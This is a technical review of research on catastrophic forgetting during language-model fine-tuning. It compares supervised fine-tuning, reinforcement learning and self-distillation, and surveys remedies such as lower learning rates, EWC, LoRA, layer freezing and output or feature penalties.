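Suppose a model credits Cecilia Payne with discovering that stars consist mostly of hydrogen and helium. After a company fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations, it credits a male astronomer instead. If the model loses many facts like this, its account of science will include fewer women, even though the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with science or gender.

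Earlier findings make it plausible that fine-tuning worsens historical bias. Fine-tuning does more damage to facts that a model recalls less reliably, which may include the achievements of people whom older texts neglected. Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model give less weight to the name in a question, and it may then rely more on what is typical of similar people.

Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models rely more on stereotypes when they understand a prompt less well. They added mistakes typical of English learners to prompts for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, as in "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." With mistakes in about 30% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on sentences that fitted gender stereotypes and 9.3 points on sentences that contradicted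 them. The largest Qwen model's accuracy fell by 5.8 and 11.3 points, respectively.

The mistakes were in the prompts and the weights hadn't changed, so this isn't evidence about forgetting. Fine-tuning the Llama model on text with similar mistakes helped. On BBQ, its bias no longer grew with the number of mistakes in the prompt, and it grew less on the pronoun test.

Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured knowledge and social bias in the same training runs for their opinion-trained models. The table shows scores before and after training for models that answered directly, averaged over five training methods. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

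| Model | MMLU, % | BBQ bias, no answer available | BBQ bias, answer available | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 → 62.0 | 0.109 → 0.153 | 0.045 → 0.060 | 0.675 → 0.635 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 → 76.9 | 0.246 → 0.181 | 0.067 → 0.070 | 0.527 → 0.508 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 64.5 → 61.8 | 0.178 → 0.179 | 0.090 → 0.109 | 0.686 → 0.659 |

All three models lost some general knowledge, at least as MMLU measures it, but their bias didn't consistently rise or fall. Llama lost the most on MMLU and had the largest rise in bias on questions without an answer. All three became less biased on CrowS-Pairs, though. One version of Llama that learned to reason before answering fell much further on MMLU, to 52.5%, yet the reasoning versions' average bias score on questions without an answer rose only to 0.126.

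Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, found that forgetting can lower a stereotype score. They fine-tuned BERT and Llama-3.2-1B on news text and measured gender bias with StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotypes. Text with the genders swapped brought BERT's score to about 50, as expected. So did text with no gendered words, which gave the model nothing to learn about gender but caused the most forgetting.

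A score of 50 doesn't necessarily mean a model is fair, though, because a model that had forgotten all its language would choose between stereotypical and other sentences at random and also score 50. The researchers measured forgetting by how poorly the model predicted text, so they can't tell whether it had lost facts that contradict stereotypes. Their result does show that forgetting doesn't always make a model look more biased.

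Neither experiment followed individual facts, so the idea that forgetting strengthens stereotypes is still a hypothesis. Harmon found heavy losses in "culture", but that category tested sports and film recommendations, so the result doesn't support the idea either. A better test would use pairs of facts that the original model knew equally well, such as a discovery by a woman and one by a man. After fine-tuning the model on unrelated material, researchers would count how many of each kind it had lost and record who it credited instead. Bias would increase even if the model lost both kinds at the same rate, provided that most of the new wrong answers named men.

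## Does supervised fine-tuning forget more than reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally does more damage than reinforcement learning (RL) at the settings researchers usually use. Several teams have attributed this to where the training answers come from. SFT trains a model to imitate answers from elsewhere, whereas RL uses answers the model has just produced. But in November 2026, researchers reran some of the main experiments and found that training more gently prevented most of the damage from SFT.

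Answers are on-policy if the model in training produced them, and off-policy if they came from anyone or anything else.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. For RL, they used GRPO, a common method in which the model attempts each problem many times and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six tests of older abilities.

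RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT also improved performance on the new tasks, but considerably reduced it on the old ones. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp fall in the older abilities.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without measurably lowering the average on the other tests. The contrast may be weaker in practice, since Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting under both methods in released models.

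### Distance from the original model

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than was practical with language models, so they built a toy task, ParityMNIST, from images of handwritten digits. A small network must name any even digit when the image shows an even one, and any odd digit when it shows an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Language tasks can also have many equally good answers.

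The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognising pictures of clothes. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any correct answer.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the new task:

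$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned networks assign to each answer. A single curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods ($R^2 = 0.96$). The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. If the relationship holds generally, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing any of the old abilities.

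In language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 in two small models. For example, when Llama 3.2 1B learned MMLU questions, training on its own earlier answers changed its outputs less than training on a larger model's answers (a KL of 39 against 48), but lowered its scores on other tests more (by 34.6 points against 28.9). Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise here too.

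### SFT with the closest correct answers

If distance from the original network causes forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its training answers keep the network close to the original. In the toy task, researchers can calculate which answers keep it closest. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, gives each even digit an 18% probability and each odd digit 2%. The closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd digits and keeps the even ones in the same proportions, at 20% each.

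Always answering 0 would be equally accurate but much further away. Measured as the divergence of the new distribution from the old one, the distances are

$$\text{20\% for each even digit: } \ln\frac{0.20}{0.18}\approx 0.11 \qquad\qquad \text{always 0: } \ln\frac{1}{0.18}\approx 1.71$$

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network by SFT on labels drawn from the closest distribution, which they call the oracle, and it forgot less than the networks trained by RL. They also found that SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. SFT can therefore forget as little as RL if it uses suitable answers.

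### Why a model's own answers keep it close

RL can find something like the oracle distribution without anyone calculating it. In its simplest form, the model produces several answers and training reinforces the correct ones. If the network in the example produces 100 answers to the picture of a 4, about 90 will be even, with roughly 18 of each even digit. Keeping only those gives each even digit a share of about 20%, just as in the oracle. In general, if $S$ is the set of correct answers and $\pi(S)$ is the model's chance of giving one, the distribution of its correct answers is

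$$q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(S)}\ \text{ for } y \text{ in } S, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=-\ln \pi(S)$$

Of all the distributions that are always correct, $q$ is the closest to the model by this measure. Each training step moves the model towards $q$, and the next step starts from its new position. SFT on outside answers doesn't favor nearby solutions in this way. If all the labels are 0, it moves the network towards outputting 0.

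Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under conditions neural networks don't generally meet, repeating the RL step leads to the solution closest to the original model. The proof also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the toy task.

Unlike SFT, RL usually makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely, which might also affect forgetting. To separate this effect from that of on-policy training, the researchers compared on-policy and off-policy methods on the chemistry task, each with and without wrong answers. Both on-policy methods forgot less, and using wrong answers made little difference.

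Chen and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the answers are generated. SFT on correct answers that the original model had produced before training still caused severe forgetting, while generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. The severe forgetting is hard to explain with the simplest version of the distance account, because the original model's own correct answers are the closest ones available. One possible explanation is that repeated training on a few fixed answers makes the model favour them over its other correct answers.

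### Two directions of KL

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of RL by comparing the model with an ideal target, $\pi^*$, instead of with the original model. SFT reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which is large if the model gives too little probability to any answer the target favours. RL with a KL penalty reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is large if the model gives high probability to answers the target rarely gives. This difference seems to favour SFT, which should push the model to cover both old and new abilities, while RL could settle on the new ones.

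They tested this idea with bell curves. The target had two humps, a large one for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. When the model had only one hump, that hump had to move away from the old knowledge to cover the new task. By the time its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old hump had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL.

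The result changed when the model had two humps of its own, one of which already covered the old knowledge. RL moved the other hump to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. SFT took some probability from the old hump to cover the new task, and the model's overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, which can already do many things, is more like the model with two humps. But RL also began to forget when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further away, so its advantage may depend on how much the model already knows about the task.

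### Self-distillation fine-tuning

RL needs a way to score answers, but many organisations have only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) therefore developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. SDFT learns from examples but trains the model on its own answers.

The method uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the question. The teacher also receives an example of a good answer, called a demonstration, with an instruction to respond in its own way. The student writes an answer, and at each word, training moves its probabilities towards those the teacher would assign at that point:

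$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the demonstration, $\hat y_{<t}$ is the student's answer so far, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the student and the teacher. The paper states the objective with the KL divergence reversed, but the researchers used this version in practice because it worked better. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes during training, unlike the frozen snapshot used in some methods.

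Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo, and the demonstration uses a forecasting tool. The student may start its answer in its usual style, and the teacher will mostly give those words similar probabilities. When the student reaches the tool's name, the teacher gives the forecasting tool a much higher probability than the student does, and the student learns from that difference. SFT would also train the student to copy the demonstration's wording.

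On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% of the questions right without demonstrations and 100% with them, so it made a good teacher when given demonstrations. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. When one model learned three skills in a row, SDFT preserved the earlier skills while SFT lost them. When a model was taught about natural disasters that happened after its pre-training, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after SDFT, compared with 80% after SFT.

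SDFT took about four times as long as SFT, and it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from demonstrations to be a good teacher. The student also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, even though it had no text to refer to.

The comparison also had a problem, because the researchers chose the settings for each competing method that gave the highest score on the new task, without considering how much the model forgot.

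### The same training, done more gently

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the tool-use experiment with different learning rates and batch sizes. Batch size is the number of examples used in each training step. With a fixed amount of data, a smaller batch means more steps, so the model can still learn the task when each step is small.

With the more aggressive SFT settings, the model scored 67.35% on tool use, but its average on six older abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. Reducing the learning rate to a fifth and the batch size from 64 to 16 kept that average at 63.54% and gave a tool-use score of 66.32%, a difference of one question on the 97-question test. A developer who looked only at the new task would therefore have chosen the settings that did more harm to the older abilities.

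Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen's experiments. The table shows the change in the score on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | SFT, aggressive | SFT, gentler | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
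| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Gentler SFT removed most of the forgetting in every case, and for MMLU it also improved the score on the new task. GRPO still forgot less in the smaller model. The aggressive SFT runs in these reruns used a learning rate 10 to 20 times that of GRPO, so part of RL's apparent advantage came from taking smaller steps.

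The aggressive settings may not match Chen's originals. Joshi and colleagues took the SFT learning rates from Chen's released training script, but Chen's paper gives a rate ten times lower for the larger model. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training on answers from the original model. They reported that this reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the new task, even with more training.

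Joshi and colleagues cite two earlier papers that also link the learning rate to forgetting. Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that smaller learning rates can reduce the harm to general abilities while keeping performance on the new task similar. Rofin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the link.

Training for longer doesn't fully replace a higher learning rate. When Joshi and colleagues added a third pass through the chemistry data at a low rate, the model improved slightly but fell short of the best scores at higher rates. Stopping high-rate training sooner wouldn't prevent severe forgetting, because it began early.

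### Choosing settings for both goals

To compare SFT with SDFT fairly, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for each method by adding the change in accuracy on the new task to the average change on nine older abilities:

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

In chemistry, the SFT settings with the highest score on the new task gained 36.8 points and lost 8.5 on the older abilities, so $U$ was 28.3. The settings with the highest $U$ gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4, which gives 33.2. Where there were enough questions, the researchers chose the settings on one set and reported results on another. Using this rule, they got the following results for Qwen2.5-7B:

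| New task | SFT: gained | SFT: lost | SDFT: gained | SDFT: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods were about equally good on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, a test of legal reasoning. With losses on older abilities limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT was also safer across a wider range of learning rates, but it still caused severe forgetting at the highest ones, so older abilities still need testing.

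Equal weighting penalizes damage to a single ability only lightly. Because $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ averages nine changes, a 9-point fall in one ability counts the same as a 1-point fall on the new task. In chemistry, the chosen SFT model lost only 1.4 points on average, but its instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 64.2%, a loss partly offset in the average by an improvement in coding. The chosen SDFT model's instruction-following score fell further, to 57.7%.

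Most of the damage was in tests that required the model to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. The model may therefore have kept much of its knowledge but become worse at producing usable answers. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to check this.

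Their results don't explain all the earlier findings. Even when they chose settings only for the new task, they couldn't reproduce as much SFT forgetting as the SDFT paper reports, and they don't know why. *RL's Razor* is also harder to dismiss because it had already compared the best trade-offs over a range of learning rates and batch sizes. Its SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost substantial older ability when trained on chemistry questions, whereas Joshi's 7-billion-parameter model lost little when trained on questions from the same source.

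### Unfamiliar words

Compared with answers from other sources, a model's own answers contain fewer tokens to which it assigns low probability. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) links this difference to reduced forgetting. Leaving the least likely tokens out of training had a similar benefit without using model-generated answers. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting more specifically to tokens that contradict the model's high-confidence predictions.

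Both accounts fit Ren's formula for the side effects of a training step. They also suggest that training on off-policy answers needn't do much harm if their wording is familiar to the model.

Training on a correct answer can cause forgetting because of how the answer is worded. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model in which several expressions mean the same thing, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". SFT teaches the model to prefer the demonstrator's expression, while RL rewards all of them equally. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, learning this preference is enough to cause errors on a task the model had mastered, even though every demonstration is correct. RL causes no errors under the same conditions. The proof covers a linear model with fixed representations, so it doesn't show how much wording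 contributes to forgetting in a language model.

### A look at the attention heads

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared how SFT and RL changed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct internally. They identified which attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, mattered for answering chemistry questions. Of the heads that were important in the original model, 52% were still important after SFT and 68% after RL. The RL-trained model also kept more of its older abilities.

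The RL model kept more of its older abilities even though its outputs on tests of those abilities were further from the original model's in KL divergence. The researchers conclude that distance in outputs may not reliably predict forgetting. But the KL law in *RL's Razor* concerns outputs on the new task, so this result doesn't directly test it.

The overlap figures should also be compared with chance. The method selected 46% of all heads in the SFT model and 51% in the RL model, so random selections of the same size would have included about 46% and 51% of the original heads. The SFT model's overlap is only slightly higher than that. The method also identified the heads using chemistry questions, the subject of the training, so they may have little to do with the abilities the model kept or lost. Because RL began from the SFT model, the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

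### Reinforcement learning can forget too

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. SFT did broader damage, particularly to Gemma, whose training answers came from a Qwen model. However, the learning rate for SFT was 50 times the rate for RL, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the settings either.

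RL may change how often a model uses each of its reasoning strategies. On a sample of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. On one coding problem, the original model used three approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same one every time. If another task needs an approach that has become rare, the model will do worse on it.

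RL can also make a model forget things it learned earlier in the same training run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if its attempts are all right or all wrong. So once the model has mastered a problem, training stops reinforcing its correct answers, and later training can undo what it learned. If the model then loses the ability completely, it never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce.

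To test whether this changing selection of problems causes forgetting, the researchers saved the successful answers from RL runs. They then used SFT to train new copies of the original model on these answers, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured forgetting as the gap between the model's best and current performance on each problem:

$$\text{unrecovered loss} = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{\tau\le t} m(q,\tau)-m(q,t)\Big]$$

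Here $m(q,t)$ is the model's chance of solving problem $q$ at point $t$ in training. A problem that the model solved 80% of the time at its best but only 50% at the end would contribute a loss of 30 points.

The original order caused more forgetting than the shuffled order in all six combinations of model and subject, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 3B on coding, which lost 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. Mixing in earlier successful answers, a form of replay, reduced forgetting in all six cases.

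These experiments measured forgetting only within the subject of the training, so they don't contradict the evidence that RL can preserve unrelated abilities. They do show a limit to the protection from on-policy answers. Training on these answers keeps each update close to the current model, but many small updates can still move the model far from an earlier version.

### Separating the source of the answers from the settings

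Joshi's results rule out the claim that SFT must forget badly because its answers are off-policy. They still support the weaker claim that on-policy training is more forgiving, since it worked across a wider range of learning rates, gave better results on the bar exam and protected the smaller Llama model more fully from forgetting. The KL law may also hold, because gentler SFT probably keeps a model's outputs closer to the original's. Joshi and colleagues also found that the size of the weight changes did not usefully predict severe forgetting, which agrees with *RL's Razor*.

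A better experiment would use one loss function for every model and change only the source of the correct answers:

| Source of the answers | Produced by the model in training? | Familiar wording? |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | No | Often not |
| A different model, reworded by the original model | No | Mostly |
| The original model, before training | Only at the start | Yes |
| The model in training, at every step | Yes | Yes |

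All four groups would start from the same model and train on the same questions, using only those that every source can answer correctly. Each group would use the same range of learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, with several random seeds. The researchers would compare models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task, and count the questions each model used to answer correctly but now got wrong on written and multiple-choice tests.

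If on-policy answers themselves reduce forgetting, the last group should forget least even when every group uses its best settings. If careful tuning is enough, the differences between groups should disappear at low learning rates. If the harm comes from unfamiliar wording, training on the reworded answers should work about as well as training on the model's own.

The researchers should also measure each model's KL divergence from the original on the new task. If models from all four groups forget the same amount at the same divergence, the source of the answers and the learning rate probably matter mainly because they affect how far the model moves from the original.

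## Which changes to training limit the damage?

A lower learning rate prevents much of the damage from fine-tuning, and training a model on its own answers, as SDFT does, can too. Other methods explicitly restrain training. Some keep the model's weights near their old values or freeze part of the network. Others hold its outputs or internal features steady, change the training data, or alter the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. Many of these methods don't need the original training data, which most companies don't release, but some also stop the model from learning new facts.

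### Penalising changes to important weights

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that matter to older tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before fine-tuning, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ estimates the weight's importance. To calculate $F_i$, a developer runs old examples through the original model and averages the squared derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight. If one weight has an importance of 100 and another has 1, moving each by 0.1 adds $0.5\lambda$ to the loss for the first and $0.005\lambda$ for the second. Training can therefore change the unimportant weights fairly freely.

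Calculating each weight's importance requires data from the model's earlier training. Kaplan and colleagues didn't have Qwen's pre-training text, so they used familiar facts from the fine-tuning set instead. With EWC and the other weight-based methods they tried, the model's accuracy on familiar facts outside that set was between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The importance estimates also go out of date during training, because they are accurate only near the model's starting weights. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated how far the weights could move before the estimates became unreliable. In its reinforcement learning runs, the weights passed that limit within about 120 steps.

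### LoRA

The weights that LoRA adds to each frozen matrix $W_0$ form the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 at rank 16. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and summarized the result in their paper's title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

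In most newer tests, LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but the size of both differences varies widely. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, taught models of 3 to 4 billion parameters facts from technical documents and recent biomedical articles. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new questions by 15.2 points and lowered scores on general tests by an average of 28.1. LoRA halved the drop to 13.7 points but raised accuracy by only 5.1. The two methods differed much less when Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B about fictional authors. LoRA gained 28.8 points, compared with 30.0 for full fine-tuning, and lost 7.4, compared with 9.6.

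In one test in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. The test used a 205-million-parameter model and the same low learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually runs at a higher one.

LoRA limits the rank of the change to a model's weights but not its size, so it can't guarantee that the model won't forget. Some of its protection may come from a default setting that leaves the output layer frozen. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) used LoRA to train a small Qwen model on Korean text. With the output layer frozen, the model forgot 12% less than with full fine-tuning, but it also learned 27% less. Training the output layer too, at the same learning rate, increased forgetting 23-fold.

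### Freezing layers and directions

Freezing part of a model can prevent forgetting, but it does so by stopping the model from learning new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model kept 93% accuracy on the held-out familiar facts and answered 95% of the familiar training questions in the required format, but it learned almost none of the new facts. This method would suit a bank that wants shorter replies, but not a hospital that wants its model to learn about new drugs.

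Which layers to freeze seems to depend on the data. When Han and colleagues trained three small models on Korean instructions, freezing the attention layers reduced forgetting by 16% to 43% and barely affected learning. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced learning by 16% to 26%. They also tried freezing the lowest layers, where Zheng and colleagues had found much of the damage in their own experiments, but this reduced learning and increased forgetting. Han and colleagues measured forgetting by how well the models predicted kinds of text they had learned earlier, which may depend on different layers than recalling particular facts does.

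Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, freeze directions within each weight matrix instead of whole layers. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by how strongly the layer responds to them. Their method, Subspace Tuning, removes any part of a training step that involves the strongest directions:

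$$\Pi(\Delta W) = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - V_kV_k^\top)$$

$U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the $k$ strongest output and input directions, respectively. Protecting 99% of the directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix leaves 41 output and 41 input directions free, so a training step can adjust only 41 × 41, or 1,681, independent quantities.

The projection has to come after the optimiser calculates the step. In a small test, Chavan and colleagues applied it to the gradient instead, and 69% of the final weight change still fell in protected directions, because the optimiser rescales each weight separately.

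Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3 models on science questions lowered their scores on older abilities by 30 to 40 points. Subspace Tuning kept models with 8 billion parameters or more within about 1% of their original scores. Recalculating the protected directions every ten steps gave the model more room to learn, but lowered scores on older abilities by a further 3 to 5 points. The new tasks tested skills and subject knowledge together, so the results don't show how many unfamiliar facts a model can learn under this restriction.

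### Holding outputs steady

Kaplan and colleagues managed to teach new facts with little forgetting by using a form of self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on familiar facts, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on familiar and new facts together, with a penalty for moving its outputs away from the teacher's:

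$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}(z_{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z_\theta/\tau)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $z$ stands for the scores of the possible tokens, and the average is over the tokens in the training batch. They set $\lambda$ to 1 and the temperature $\tau$ to 0.5. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01, so the comparison depends mainly on the most likely tokens.

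Accuracy on the held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 under ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned almost as many new facts, with a final gap of less than 1.5 points.

The penalty applies to the new facts too, even though the teacher gets them wrong. A simplified calculation shows why the model can still learn them. If $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1, the loss for a new fact with answer $a$ is lowest at

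$$p(y)=\tfrac12\big(\mathbf{1}[y=a]+p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=a]$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Suppose the correct answer is Greece, but the teacher gives Greece a probability of 0.02 and Peru 0.7. The best compromise gives Greece 0.51 and Peru 0.35. The model now answers correctly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing Greece towards 1. Stopping earlier probably disturbs the answers for similar places less.

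Kaplan and colleagues also tested the method on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Another language model judged how often the tuned model's answers were better than a reference model's:

| Training | Preferred answers | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

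Ordinary fine-tuning did much less harm here than in the experiment with thousands of new facts. With both remedies, factual accuracy ended higher than it started, perhaps because the model had become better at answering questions.

### Why a penalty on weights failed

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether any restraint would have limited the damage. They taught the model 10,000 facts about invented places while penalising its weights for moving away from an earlier snapshot, and matched the penalty's strength to that of self-distillation. The model still lost about 10 points on real places, much as it did without a penalty. A stronger penalty reduced this drop only by making the model worse at learning the new facts.

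Two weight changes of the same size can have very different effects. One may raise Greece's score for Milan above Italy's, while another leaves every country's score for Milan unchanged. A penalty on how far the weights move treats both changes the same, whereas a penalty on outputs limits changes to the scores, where interference between similar places causes harm. Self-distillation also shifted the model's internal representations of real places by only about 5%, compared with 11% under ordinary fine-tuning.

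EWC should have some of the same advantage, since it weights each change by its effect on the outputs. Kumar and colleagues show that for a small change $\Delta\theta$, the two kinds of penalty are nearly the same:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_{\theta^*+\Delta\theta})\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

But $F$ is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, and EWC normally keeps only its diagonal, which ignores how weights interact. EWC also calculates those entries once, whereas an output penalty compares the actual outputs at every step.

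### Holding features steady

A related method, LDIFS, restrains the numbers inside the network. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, developed it for image models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text. It adds this penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big\|\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

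$\Phi$ collects a model's features for image $x_i$ from several layers, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The images all come from the new training data. To measure forgetting, the researchers trained a simple new classifier on each model's features and tested it on other tasks. This checks whether the features still distinguish the old concepts, even if the model's original classifier no longer works.

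Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP to read house numbers lowered its average accuracy on eight other tasks by 8.7 points. LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the model's features during fine-tuning, cut that loss to 0.3 points and reached 97.0% accuracy on house numbers, compared with 97.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing the distance between weights also reduced forgetting in these image models, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on the new task more than LDIFS did. On German traffic signs, ordinary fine-tuning reached 98.5% accuracy, LDIFS 97.8%, and the weight penalty 95.0%.

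### Choosing which outputs to protect

When LDIFS penalized feature changes on satellite images, the model's features for images of animals and traffic signs also stayed close to the originals. Penalizing changes to a language model's outputs doesn't always protect it on other data in this way. Chavan and colleagues added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model during fine-tuning and found that a weak penalty didn't prevent forgetting, while a strong one mostly prevented learning.

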